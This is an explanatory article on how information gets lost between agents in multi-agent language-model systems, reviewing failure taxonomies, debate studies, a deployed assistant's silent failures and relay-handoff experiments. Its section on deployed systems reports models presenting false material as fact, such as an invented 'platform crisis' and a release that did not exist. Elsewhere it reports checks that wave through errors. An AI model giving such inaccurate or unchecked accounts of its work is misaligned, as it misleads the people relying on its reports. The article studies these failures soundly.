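# Information loss and partial views in multi-agent language-model systems

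## What does each agent in a multi-agent system see?

A multi-agent system is a group of AI programs that divide a task and pass text or files to one another. Each program, called an agent, is a language model with a role, instructions and usually tools, and it acts in steps toward a goal. Companies use these systems to research questions, write software and answer customers. Each agent works from its own limited text rather than from everything the group has read, and a fact one agent has reaches another only through a message or a file.

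Human organizations have a similar problem. The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organization's ordinary structure keeps its members from knowing about a danger or judging it correctly, even though no one is hiding it.

### One agent and its context

A language model takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its context is all the text it can see when it produces the next output: its instructions, the user's request, its own earlier replies and any text its tools have returned. The model has no other information except what it learned in training.

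Tools are what make the model an agent. It asks for a web search, say, or for a command to run; the surrounding software carries out the request and adds the result to the context; the model reads the longer context and chooses again. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write this loop as three equations for agent *i* at step *t*:

$$\alpha_{i,t} = \pi_i(h_{i,t}), \qquad o_{i,t} = E(\alpha_{i,t}), \qquad h_{i,t+1} = h_{i,t} \oplus (\alpha_{i,t}, o_{i,t})$$

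Here *h* is the agent's history, π is the rule the model uses to pick an action α, *E* is the environment, and *o* is what the environment returns. The last equation appends the action and its result to the history, which the software shortens if it grows too long. Because π takes only the agent's own history as input, what another agent has read cannot affect the choice of action until it appears in that history.

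The context has a maximum size, called the context window, but problems start before the window is full. He (2026), in *Context Engineering for AI Agents*, describes "context rot", in which the model recalls what is in its context less accurately as the number of tokens grows. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* attributes this partly to the design of the models, which relate every token to every other. A thousand tokens make about a million pairs, and a hundred thousand make about ten billion.

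The usual remedy for a long history is compaction, which replaces it with a shorter summary so that work can continue. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the model summarizes its own history, keeping design decisions and unresolved bugs, and continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently. Even an agent working alone can lose information this way, and Anthropic warns that aggressive compaction can discard "subtle but critical context whose importance only becomes apparent later."

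### Why builders divide the work

Limited context is one reason to use several agents. Commonly, an orchestrator divides the work among subagents. A subagent may read tens of thousands of tokens of web pages or code and, according to Anthropic, often returns a summary of 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. If it read 50,000 tokens and returned 1,500, the summary would be 3% as long as the material it read. Most of what the summary leaves out is probably clutter, and the purpose of the arrangement is to keep clutter out of the orchestrator's context.

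Speed is another reason to split work among agents. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes a request for all the board members of the information-technology companies in the S&P 500. A single agent searching the companies one by one failed to find the answer, but a lead agent succeeded by dividing the list among subagents that searched at the same time.

Builders also divide work so that each agent can specialize. A subagent that migrates databases can have pages of instructions that would only distract the others, and one that reviews documents can have no tools for changing them. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* recommends splitting work only when the next branch needs different instructions, tools or policy.

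All three benefits come with a loss of information. A single agent keeps one history and can draw on all of it at every step of its reasoning. When several agents share the task, they must compress the common history into messages, and some of it is lost. Kim and colleagues call this a "coordination tax". Each agent has only a partial view, meaning the part of the task's facts, rules and history in its own context.

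### What crosses from one agent to another

How much an agent sees depends on the software. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* lists what a Claude Code subagent has when it starts: its own instructions, a message from the orchestrator describing the task, usually the project's standing instruction files, a snapshot of the state of the code, and a few optional items. It does not have the user's conversation with the orchestrator or the files the orchestrator has already read. Anthropic's guide for developers calls the task message the only channel from orchestrator to subagent, and tells developers to include any file paths, error messages or decisions the subagent needs. Only the subagent's final message returns to the orchestrator, which may summarize it for the user.

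Subagents may also lack the project's standing rules. Two of Claude Code's built-in subagents, one for searching code and one for planning, start without the project's instruction files to keep them fast and inexpensive. Anthropic reasons that most rules don't need to reach these subagents because the main agent still has the rules when it reads their results, and it advises users to restate any rule that a subagent must follow. Subagents can also start other subagents, by default down to three layers, so a detail found in the lowest layer must be included in three successive reports to reach the main agent.

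Systems can avoid these partial views by passing on the full history. Claude Code also offers a "fork", a subagent that inherits the whole parent conversation. In OpenAI's software for building agents, one agent can pass unfinished work to another through a handoff. According to OpenAI's *Handoffs*, the receiving agent takes over the conversation and sees all of the earlier history unless the developer adds a filter, such as a ready-made one that removes every tool call. Full copying avoids losing information in the transfer, but it also fills the next agent's context with the material that dividing the work was supposed to keep out.

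A system's topology is the pattern of who can send messages to whom. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes three common ones. In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next. In a star, a central controller exchanges messages with every worker. In a mesh, agents talk to one another directly. Kim and colleagues add a hybrid of star and mesh, and an independent arrangement in which agents work without contact and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them. A star with four workers needs four links, while a full mesh of four agents needs six, and the number of links in a mesh grows roughly with the square of the number of agents.

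A mesh gives a fact more routes between agents, but an agent still has to send it. In an experimental mode of Claude Code, for example, agents message each other and share a task list, but the lead agent's conversation history does not carry over to its teammates, according to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*. *InconLens* (2026) describes the star as among the most widely used designs in practice and credits its orchestrator with a "global view of task progress." An orchestrator can know exactly which subtasks are complete and still lack most of what the subagents read while completing them.

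Whoever reads the trace, the recorded sequence of an agent system's messages, tool calls and results, has the widest view. Traces are long. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined more than 150 that averaged over 15,000 lines each. Claude Code stores each subagent's transcript in a separate file. Compacting the main conversation does not affect that file, but Claude Code deletes it after 30 days by default.

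### Six facts and four agents

In an invented example, a volunteer at a sports club asks for a short report on which minibus to buy. The request contains three conditions: the club needs the bus by 1 March, it wants to see costs over five years, and its insurer covers only vehicles of up to 3.5 tonnes.

The orchestrator asks a researcher to find a suitable new bus, its price and its fuel cost. The researcher reads a dealer's website and picks a model at £41,000. A footnote says the price excludes tax, and a long table of specifications lists the loaded weight as 3.8 tonnes. The researcher calculates a yearly fuel bill, assuming the bus covers 20,000 km a year. Its summary to the orchestrator contains the model, the price, the note about tax and the fuel bill.

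The orchestrator's context is nearly full, so the software compacts it. The new summary has the £41,000 but not the tax note. The orchestrator uses that summary to brief a writer, and includes the five-year requirement and the insurer's limit. A reviewer (an agent that judges another agent's output, also called a verifier) then gets the writer's brief and the draft, and compares them.

| Fact | Orchestrator, after the request | Researcher, after its search | Orchestrator, after the researcher's summary | Orchestrator, after compaction | Writer, after its brief | Reviewer, with brief and draft |
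|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Club needs the bus by 1 March | yes | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Club wants costs over five years | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Insurer's limit is 3.5 tonnes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Price excludes tax | no | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Loaded bus weighs 3.8 tonnes | no | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Fuel bill assumes 20,000 km a year | no | yes | no | no | no | no |

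The tax note is lost. Two agents had it, but by the time the writer starts, the researcher has finished and no working agent has the note. It remains only in the researcher's stored transcript. The writer puts £41,000 in the draft, and the reviewer approves the figure because it matches the brief. With tax at 20%, the club will pay £49,200.

### Five different faults

The club's report turns out to be wrong in five ways, and they call for different repairs.

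The orchestrator had the deadline throughout but left it out of both briefs, so the researcher had no reason to look up delivery times. Cemri and colleagues call this "information withholding", which covers any failure, deliberate or not, to share data that could affect another agent's decisions. The fix is to write fuller briefs. Anthropic ran into the problem when its lead agent wrote instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent studied the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic now wants every brief to contain an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries.

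In the tax note case, the researcher sent the fact but a later summary dropped it, so a better brief to the researcher would not have helped. Cemri and colleagues describe a related failure, "loss of conversation history", in which an agent unexpectedly reverts to an earlier state of the conversation. Loss through compaction is harder to notice because the summary reads as if it were complete.

The writer received the five-year requirement but failed to act on it, giving costs for the first year only. The reviewer has a fair chance of catching this omission because its copy of the brief includes the same requirement, but it has no such chance with the deadline or the tax note.

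The running costs rest on incompatible assumptions about mileage. The writer had no mileage figure, so it assumed 8,000 km a year to estimate maintenance. It then added the result to a fuel bill that the researcher had based on 20,000 km. The user had never mentioned mileage, and either guess would have been reasonable if both agents had used it. Cemri and colleagues count proceeding on a wrong assumption as a failure to ask for clarification, and either agent could have asked.

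The bus's weight also puts it outside the club's insurance. The orchestrator, the writer and the reviewer all have the weight limit, but only the researcher has the bus's weight. No agent's context contains both numbers, so no agent could find this error by rereading its own text. The writer might have thought to ask what the bus weighs, but nothing in its context would have looked wrong if it did not. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources argues in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026) that nobody can identify multi-agent failures by examining individual agents. That is right about the bus's weight but too strong as a general rule, since the writer's context alone is enough to show that the five-year costs are missing.

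The categories overlap, because the researcher never sent the weight or the mileage either. They are also hard to tell apart from outside, since the club sees only a report with something missing or wrong. Cemri and colleagues caution that missing information can come from withholding, ignored input or mismanaged context. To find the cause, someone has to open the trace and look for the fact in the context of the agent that first had it, in each later message and summary, and in the context of the agent that needed it.

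## Which failures have been counted, and how many are losses of information?

Following one fact through a trace shows where it went. To measure how often facts go missing, researchers need many traces and a common list of faults, called a failure taxonomy, which names and defines each type of failure. A reader marks the types that occur in each trace, and researchers count the marks to calculate how common each type is. Much later work builds on the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) from Cemri and colleagues.

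### How six experts built MAST

Cemri and colleagues began without categories. They collected 150 traces from five systems that write programs or solve math problems, and six experts each spent more than 20 hours reading them. The experts noted failures, compared notes across systems, grouped similar failures, and stopped when further traces showed nothing new. Sociologists developed this procedure, called grounded theory. It produced 14 types of failure, or "failure modes", in three categories.

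The team then checked that different people would apply the list in the same way. Three annotators labeled five traces independently, talked through their disagreements, and rewrote, merged or dropped definitions. They did this three times, covering 15 traces in all. Their agreement in the final rounds averaged 0.88 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

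Here $p_o$ is the proportion of judgments on which the annotators agree, and $p_e$ is the proportion on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. Correcting for chance matters because most failure modes are absent from most traces, so two people who always answered "absent" would agree most of the time. A kappa of 0.88 is high, although the annotators reached it after adjusting the definitions together. It shows that they used the labels consistently, but they could still agree on a label that misses the real cause.

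Reading all 1,642 traces this way was impractical, so OpenAI's o1 model labeled the full collection, using the definitions and some examples that people had labeled. The published percentages come from these labels. The model and human experts agreed on 94% of the judgments compared. The kappa was 0.77, which implies that chance would have produced agreement on about 74%. The model found 77% of the failures that the experts had marked and missed the rest. The experts had also marked about 83% of the failures it reported.

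### The 14 modes and their shares

The 1,642 traces come from seven systems. These are the shares that Cemri and colleagues report:

| Category | Failure mode | What happens | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification | An agent breaks a stated requirement | 11.8% |
| System design | Disobeying the role specification | An agent acts outside its role | 1.5% |
| System design | Step repetition | An agent redoes finished work | 15.7% |
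| System design | Loss of conversation history | Recent exchanges drop out of the context | 2.8% |
| System design | Unaware of termination conditions | Agents carry on when they should stop | 12.4% |
| Misalignment between agents | Conversation reset | A dialogue starts over for no good reason | 2.2% |
| Misalignment between agents | Failure to ask for clarification | An agent goes ahead on unclear or incomplete information | 6.8% |
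| Misalignment between agents | Task derailment | Agents drift away from the goal | 7.4% |
| Misalignment between agents | Information withholding | An agent doesn't pass on a fact that another could use | 0.85% |
| Misalignment between agents | Ignored input | An agent disregards what another told it | 1.9% |
| Misalignment between agents | Reasoning–action mismatch | An agent's action doesn't follow from its reasoning | 13.2% |
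| Verification | Premature termination | Work ends too early | 6.2% |
| Verification | No or incomplete verification | Agents skip all or part of a check | 8.2% |
| Verification | Incorrect verification | A check fails to catch an error | 9.1% |

Four failure modes involve information that an agent had, or should have received, but then lacked or did not use: lost history, reset, withholding and ignored input. Together they make up 7.75%. Failure to ask for clarification is a borderline case, because the agent lacks information and guesses instead of asking. Including it brings the total to 14.55%. A stricter count would include only withholding and ignored input, which make up 2.75%, because lost history and resets can also happen to an agent working alone.

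The 14 figures add up to 100%, apart from rounding, so they must be shares of all the labels rather than shares of runs. One run can have many labels, so a failure mode with a small share can still affect many runs. Cemri and colleagues give raw counts for some of the runs. In 100 runs of ChatDev, a system that imitates a software company, with every agent using the small model CodeLlama-7b, the labeler marked 801 failures. It found lost history in 46 of the 100 runs, but those 46 labels are only about 6% of the 801.

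Rare failure modes may also do more damage than common ones. Cemri and colleagues compared successful and failed runs of ChatDev and MetaGPT, another simulated software company. Lost history, resets and withheld information each appeared in about 5% of the failed runs and in none of the successful ones, while faulty checks were common in both. But the evidence is thin, because the percentages are consistent with a sample of about 20 failed runs per system, in which 5% would be one run.

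### What the labels miss

Someone labeling the sports club's minibus report could mark the reviewer's approval of the £41,000 price as incorrect verification and the missing deadline as disobeying the task specification. Both faults began when a fact failed to reach an agent, but neither would count toward the 7.75% unless the labeler also traced it to the omission. Verification failures and broken requirements together make up 35.3% of the labels, and an unknown share of those may result from lost information. Cemri and colleagues report that some pairs of failure modes tend to occur together, with correlations as high as 0.63, and warn that an automated labeler may confuse different causes that have similar symptoms.

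Not all of the 35.3% can be hidden losses, though. ChatDev includes the customer's request in the instructions for every role, from chief executive to tester. When Cemri and colleagues asked it for a Wordle game that picks a new word each day and has no fixed word bank, it wrote a program with a fixed list, even though every agent had been given the requirement.

The choice of systems probably lowers the count more than the labeling does. ChatDev and MetaGPT account for 760 of the 1,642 traces, and most of their tasks are familiar programs such as tic-tac-toe or Sudoku, where a model can fill many gaps from its training. Another 597 come from agents answering math problems (429 traces) or general-knowledge questions (168), which are usually short enough for every agent to read in full. Only 30 traces, under 2%, come from the AppWorld setup, in which a supervisor has the user's personal details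 and separate specialists know how to operate each app. These agents have to exchange facts to get anything done, and Cemri and colleagues take their main example of withholding from a phone agent and such a supervisor. A low rate of withheld facts across the collection is therefore weak evidence about how often facts are withheld in a research system whose subagents each read tens of thousands of tokens that no other agent sees.

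### Older models and newer ones

More than half of the traces come from GPT-4, GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini, and the rest come from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and CodeLlama-7b. All of these models are old by the standards of late 2026, and the frequency of lost history in particular depends heavily on the model. The labeler found 70 cases of lost history in the 400 traces from Qwen and CodeLlama, the two open-weight models (anyone can download their weights), and 69 of those cases were in CodeLlama's traces.

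A newer set of traces shows the same pattern. *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) applied MAST to 310 traces of an agent that diagnoses faults in computer infrastructure. The agent lost its conversation history in 24% of traces when it ran on GPT-OSS-120B, in 7% on Kimi-K2 and in none on Gemini-3-Flash. These are shares of traces, so they aren't comparable with the 2.8% from MAST. Failed runs on Gemini-3-Flash, the strongest model, averaged 2.6 kinds of fault per trace, compared with 4.7 on Kimi-K2 and 5.3 on GPT-OSS-120B.

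Sebin and colleagues found that the stronger model was much better at keeping track of its own history. But they studied one agent with its tools, with no other agent that could withhold information, so their result doesn't show that stronger models have solved the problem of information loss between agents.

### Two sets of totals in circulation

MAST's breakdown of failures differs between versions. The version with 1,642 traces has 44.2% for specification problems, 32.35% for misalignment between agents and 23.5% for verification. An earlier version has 41.77%, 36.94% and 21.30%. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (Liu, 2026) gives the earlier figures and attributes them to an analysis of more than 200 traces. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on agent failures, gives rounded versions of the same figures.

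The changes are modest, and in both versions design problems have the largest share and verification the smallest. But the share for misalignment between agents fell by more than four percentage points when the collection grew, so these numbers depend on which systems the researchers chose to run. The shares also differ between systems. Cemri and colleagues report that, with GPT-4o on the same programming tasks, MetaGPT had 60% to 68% fewer failures of design and coordination than ChatDev but 1.56 times as many failures of verification.

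Assuming that the same shares apply to another system is therefore risky. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which proposes a new design for automated investigations, quotes the newer totals and argues that its design eliminates the two categories responsible for over two-thirds of observed failures. The figures match those from the seven systems in MAST to the decimal, and a different system could have a quite different mix of failures.

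### Repairs to ChatDev

Cemri and colleagues also used their findings to improve ChatDev. On 32 small programming tasks, the original system succeeded 25% of the time. When they rewrote the role instructions so that only the more senior agent in a conversation could end it, success rose to 34.4%. Another version, which succeeded 40.6% of the time, changed the topology so that work looped until the chief technology officer agent confirmed that the program satisfied every review or the system reached a maximum number of rounds.

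Other authors often quote these gains as 9.4% and 15.6%. They are percentage points, equal to three and five more working programs on 32 tasks. On HumanEval, a standard set of short coding problems where ChatDev already scored 89.6%, the same two changes added 0.7 and 1.9 points. The team also tried to improve a pair of math-solving agents. Better instructions helped with both models tested, but a new arrangement with a separate verifier gave a clear gain only with GPT-4o.

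The repairs show that a system's design affects its results even when the model stays the same. They provide much less evidence about lost information, because they changed who could end a conversation and when the work counted as finished, and neither change was meant to give an agent a fact it lacked. An experiment on information loss would keep those rules fixed and change only what each agent could see.

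### Debates that end in the wrong answer

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that debate a question instead of dividing up a task. Usually, three, five or seven agents first answered alone, then saw each other's answers, explanations and stated confidence, and could revise for up to five rounds in total. In coding tasks, agents similarly wrote and reviewed programs over several rounds. The questions covered medicine, finance, ethics and general knowledge, and some required combining facts from several documents. Of 7,300 runs, 3,543 ended with a wrong result, and the team analyzed the 3,211 of those that went beyond one round.

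The researchers fixed six broad categories in advance and built the rest of their taxonomy largely with small OpenAI models, which summarized each failed debate, proposed labels and helped sort them. To test the taxonomy, three people read each of 200 failed debates and described what went wrong without seeing its labels. The taxonomy had a specific label for 93.4% of the errors they described.

Failures of recovery appeared in 94.9% of the failed debates, and failures of consensus, such as settling on an answer too early, in 83.4%. These shares add up to far more than 100% because one debate can have several labels. A recovery failure means that the group did not detect or repair an error, or did not keep the better answer. A high share is to be expected, because nearly every debate that runs for several rounds and still ends wrong will fit that description.

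The comparison with successful debates is more informative. Pitre and colleagues took 500 debates that had ended with the right answer and found at least one error in 91.2% of them. This is how the broad categories compare, with the coding tasks left out:

| Type of failure | Failed debates | Successful debates |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery or correction | 94% | 37% |
| Consensus or decision | 93% | 51% |
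| Coordination | 53% | 14% |
| Use of tools or evidence | 38% | 39% |
| Reasoning or understanding of the task | 35% | 35% |
| Communication | 18% | 35% |

Reasoning errors were equally common whether the group ended up right or wrong, but the groups that ended up right were much better at recovering from them. Pitre and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is weakened by a difference in the labeling model's instructions. The instructions for failed debates were written on the assumption that something had gone wrong, while those for successful debates left out the outcome and allowed the model to report no errors. That difference probably explains the odd last row, where communication errors appear to be more common in successful debates. The team therefore draws conclusions only from the large gaps.

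Some of their results need no labeling model, because the questions have known answers. In 13.5% of all debates, at least one agent outside the majority had the right answer in the first round, but the group still finished with a wrong one. Such an agent won the group over in only 5.78% of debates. Larger groups did worse. With three agents, the group overrode a correct minority in 11.37% of debates and followed it in 7.87%. With seven agents, the figures were 17.70% and 2.50%. Adding agents makes it more likely that at least one is right, but it also makes that agent easier to outvote.

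### Why a debate shows so little lost information

Very few of these failures seem to come from a fact that never reached an agent. Pitre and colleagues used the label "poor information sharing" for only 29 of the 3,211 failed debates (0.9%), or 0.2% as a share of all labels, which is how MAST counts. They found that agents ignored or failed to share a tool result or piece of evidence in 300 debates (9.3%). In 393 (12.2%), the agents' roles or their access to material led to missing information or poor coordination. These groups can overlap, and the labels mix missing facts with other problems, so the counts can't be soundly added together.

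The low figure for sharing results mostly from the setup. After the first round, every agent sees the others' answers and explanations, so a correct answer has already reached everyone by the time the group rejects it. The matching category in MAST is therefore ignored input, at 1.9%, rather than withheld information. Pitre and colleagues also note that their debates exclude software development, shared workspaces, and long tasks in which agents interact through files and memory. Summaries and handoffs can lose the most information in those settings.

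MAST covers systems that divide work, but its labelers have no record of which facts mattered or who should have passed them on, so they must judge both from the trace. In a debate, a program can prove that a group had the right answer and dropped it by looking for that answer among the first replies. It is hard to prove the same about a footnote in a web page that one subagent read.

Papers that use the same list of failure modes can still define a mode differently. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies MAST to groups of agents that make probability forecasts. It classifies the collapse of a minority view as a communication breakdown, without choosing a specific mode. Another failure, in which agents converged on a midpoint, fits no single mode cleanly. The nearest match the paper offers is mode 2.4, which it describes as agents interpreting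 the same target differently, whereas MAST defines 2.4 as withholding information.

An experiment by Pitre and colleagues suggests that missing facts cause far more failures than the failure labels indicate. On questions that require facts from several documents, groups that could not retrieve evidence failed 74.6% of the time, compared with 36.4% for groups that could. Retrieval also reduced premature consensus and persistent wrong framing, although neither label mentions missing evidence. In many of these debates, the agents seem to have agreed too early because they lacked evidence. No agent had that evidence, so it was not lost between agents. Still, because a label describes how a failure looks in the trace, counting labels can miss a cause that supplying the missing facts can reveal.

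### Failures in deployed systems

A benchmark task ends with a score, but a deployed system can run for months, and its worst failures may go undetected. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) examines 22 incidents over eight weeks in a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends the results to its owner. In every incident, the automatic checks reported no problems while something was broken.

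Wu sorted the incidents by how the error escaped notice:

- Eight came from a step that someone forgot, or from a diagnostic tool that could not see the problem.
- Five were cases in which the software swallowed an error or stripped away its cause.
- Four came from wrong assumptions in the design.
- Four ended with the system presenting false material as fact.
- One came from a quirk of the operating environment.

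The group of five, which makes up 23% of incidents, comes closest to lost information. In one of them, an evening news digest failed two days running with the message "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway" because earlier jobs had used up the free quota of a backup model provider. The provider's reply included this explanation, but three layers of software each passed on a little less of it, and the owner got an alert with nothing to act on. The club's tax note lost information in the same way, but here ordinary code did the shortening.

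The false reports are also losses of information, at least in part. In one incident, the text of an error message ended up where a model expected news, and the model wrote a confident analysis of a "platform crisis" at the AI company Hugging Face. In another, the software gave a model a list of relevant research papers with no explanation of why they were there. The model concluded that the owner's project had shipped and announced a release that did not exist. Both times the text arrived intact, but its provenance, the record of where it came from, was lost.

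People found about 70% of the 22 incidents by reading the output and noticing something odd. The 4,286 automated tests caught almost none, partly by definition, since a failure that a test catches never becomes a silent one. The study also covers only one system, and the system's owner and an AI assistant that had helped build it classified the incidents, so there is no measure of agreement to compare with MAST's 0.88. The 23% is a share of the silent failures in that system, so it doesn't give a rate for failures in general.

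Some losses don't appear in execution traces. If an agent's saved notes disappear in a restart, for example, the trace of its last run may look perfect. *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (2026) examines what happens when a hosting platform restarts, replaces or shuts down an agent that is working correctly. It compares the agent software's requirements with the guarantees in the platform's documentation, rather than collecting failed runs.

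### Do the taxonomies agree?

The studies agree on some broad points. Poor checking is a major category in MAST, and Sebin and colleagues found incorrect verification to be the strongest predictor of failure on newer models. Coordination problems also recur. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) asked practitioners to assess a four-dimension taxonomy of agent faults. Several added problems specific to multi-agent systems, including misread messages and coordination breakdowns. One wrote that coordination causes "the biggest problems", ahead of failures of individual tools.

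Albayaydh and colleagues treat the overlap between taxonomies as evidence that their categories are sound. This evidence is weak for multi-agent systems. Only two of the 27 papers they draw on deal mainly with coordination between agents, and that part of their taxonomy comes mainly from MAST, so the two were almost certain to match.

There is no agreement on how common information loss is. Liu ranks the decay of information between agents first among five types of silent failure, at 31.2%. In the same paper, Liu theorizes that disorder in agent systems grows inevitably, claims that the five types account for more than 130 failures described elsewhere, and proposes an engineering remedy. The 31.2% deserves little weight, because a scheme that can fit every known failure is a poor way to measure how common one of them is.

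The choice of categories can change the result even when labelers are careful. *MASLab* (2025) examined AgentVerse, a system that recruits a team of agents for each question, running on a 14-billion-parameter model. Format errors, in which a model's reply lacked the structure the software required, made up 22% of failures on one set of questions and 57% on another. MAST has no mode for format errors, so a labeler using it would have to put them in another category, perhaps disobeying the task specification, and every other share would shift.

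Information loss accounts for 0.2% of labels in debates, where agents see nearly everything, 8% to 15% in MAST, and 23% of silent incidents in one deployed assistant. Averaging these figures would be meaningless because they measure different things in different systems. The MAST range is the most useful for teams that divide work, though it is more likely to be too low than too high for systems whose agents read a lot of material separately. To get a better estimate, a researcher has to know in advance which facts each agent needs, which is easiest when the researcher has planted those facts.

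## How much of what an agent has learned survives a written handoff?

When an agent fails after taking over another's work through a written handoff, it is hard to tell why. The first agent may never have worked out a fact its successor needed, or it may have worked it out but left it out of the note. The fact is missing from the note in both cases, but better instructions for writing notes can help only in the second.

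On most real tasks, nobody can check what the first agent had worked out. Yibo Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, avoided this problem by testing agents in small artificial worlds whose rules were fixed in advance.

### Fifty-six worlds with hidden rules

Each world is a text program whose goal the agent must discover for itself. The agent reads a screen, types up to five short actions, and repeats this until it reaches the goal, runs out of moves or triggers a rule that ends the game. Liu calls each attempt a life. Five marks on the screen show progress, and the score for a life is the highest mark reached.

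One world has two dials, two buttons and four lamps, and its rules don't appear on the screen. Two of the lamps show the required dial settings. The first button starts a timed operation and earns the first mark. The second completes the operation, but only if the dials match those settings and the agent has made one further move. If three moves pass without a correct completion, everything stops. The agent wins by completing the operation four times.

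Every world has 16 versions with the same rules but different layouts and starting values. Consecutive lives always use different versions, so rules always help the next player, but a memorized route is nearly useless. Each world also comes with a list of five to eight facts and a "designer's note" that states all the rules in at most 300 characters. The weakest model in the study reached the goal in 0.6% of lives without this note and in 95.8% with it, which shows that 300 characters are enough to convey the rules and that an agent can use them once it has them.

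### One agent with eight lives, or eight agents with one each

Liu's main comparison is between a single agent that plays eight lives and keeps its whole history ("memory") and a chain of eight agents that play one life each ("relay"). In the relay, each agent starts with only a 300-character note from its predecessor. It then writes the next note from that note and its own life. Two control chains fill in the steps between these extremes:

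| Condition | What the player has from earlier lives | What the note's writer can read |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Its own full history | No note |
| Record relay | The full record of every earlier life | No note |
| Compaction relay | A 300-character note | The full record of every life so far |
| Relay | A 300-character note | The previous note and one life |

Each condition differs from the next in one respect, so the total loss splits into three parts. With *M*, *F*, *C* and *R* as the average scores in the four conditions, from top to bottom:

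$$M - R = \underbrace{(M - F)}_{\text{changing the agent}} + \underbrace{(F - C)}_{\text{compressing once}} + \underbrace{(C - R)}_{\text{compressing repeatedly}}$$

The scores are averages over lives five to eight, when the agents have had time to learn.

All six models learned less in the relay, where agents passed on written notes, than with their full history. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 1.96 marks with no information, 3.77 in the relay and 4.41 with its full history. The full history therefore raised its average by 2.45 marks, and the relay lost 0.64 marks, or 26%, of that gain. The loss ranged from 19% for GPT-6 Astra to 48% for GPT-5.6 Luna. For four of the six models, the eighth agent in the chain did about as well as a single agent in its fourth life. For the other two, it did worse.

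### Compressing once and compressing repeatedly

Liu ran both control chains with three models, each on the ten worlds where that model had lost the most. The losses below are in marks:

| Model | Total loss | Changing the agent | Compressing once | Compressing repeatedly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.31 | −0.49 | 0.72 | 1.08 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.59 | −0.05 | 0.82 | 1.82 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.03 | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.81 |

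A new agent with the complete record did not do measurably worse than the agent that had played the earlier lives, and with GPT-6 Astra it did slightly better. For the two stronger models, most of the performance loss with written notes came from writing each note from the previous one. Notes of the same length written from the full record recovered 82% of the loss for GPT-6 Astra and 70% for GPT-6.1 Sol, but only 40% for GPT-5.6 Terra, apparently because it is worse at summarizing a long record.

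These percentages may be somewhat too high. Liu picked the worlds because the relay had done badly on them, and some of that poor performance was probably bad luck that a second set of runs would not repeat. On all 56 worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol recovered 0.39 of its 0.64 marks, or 61%.

Longer notes also helped. On its ten worst worlds, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 1.65 in the relay with a 300-character limit and 3.83 with 1,500, but doubling the limit to 3,000 brought no further gain. Liu attributes the improvement to longer notes having room for raw observations as well as conclusions. Changing the instructions had much less effect. The score was 1.98 when the writer was asked to revise the inherited note, and 1.57 when the writer was asked to list what was confirmed, ruled out and still open.

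### What the notes left out

Liu shows the notes that GPT-6.1 Sol wrote about one world whose whole rule fits in 261 characters. As the relay went on, guesses about what had ended each life accumulated in the notes. When the model could also read the earlier records, it found the rule.

In the world with the dials, for example, the first agent might press the button that starts the operation, turn the dials at random and run out of time. It can report that pressing the button earned a mark and that the game then stopped, but it has no reason to record what the lamps looked like. The second agent sees different lamps and fails in the same way. A writer with the records of both attempts could start comparing lamps with dial settings, but the second agent has only its own lamps and the first agent's note about the button.

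To measure what the notes contained, Liu had a separate model answer a multiple-choice question about each fact using only the note. In GPT-6.1 Sol's relays, the share of facts stated correctly rose from 30% after the first life to 50% by the fifth and stayed there. A fact that was right in one note was still right in the next 89% of the time, while a missing fact appeared in the next note 14% of the time. On 12 worlds that included the ten worst, late relay notes had 24% of the facts right, and notes written from the full record had 47%.

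The loss depended on how long a world took to learn. GPT-6.1 Sol lost 0.03 marks on worlds that its single agent solved within two lives, but 1.01 on those it solved after the fourth life or not at all. The weaker models lost most on worlds that the strongest models found easy. A better model therefore still loses marks, but on harder problems. Liu does not claim that losses on real work would be the same size.

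### Facts that are already written down

Rewriting a message many times loses little information when the model is strong, the facts are explicit, and there is room for all of them. Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, gave agents short briefs containing 12 facts, such as who owned a task and when it was due, and had six agents in a row restate the whole brief. With a strong model, at least 97.3% of the facts survived all six steps in every message format. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 61% to 82% survived.

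Zeng's agents didn't have to work anything out, and no length limit forced them to choose what to pass on. They copied errors as reliably as correct information. When Zeng replaced a name with a wrong one halfway through the small model's chains, the wrong name was still there three steps later in 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the format.

### Summaries of summaries in working agents

Agents that compact their own history usually start each compaction from the output of the last one, which is the method that hurt Liu's agents most. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) points out that each compaction can therefore only discard more information.

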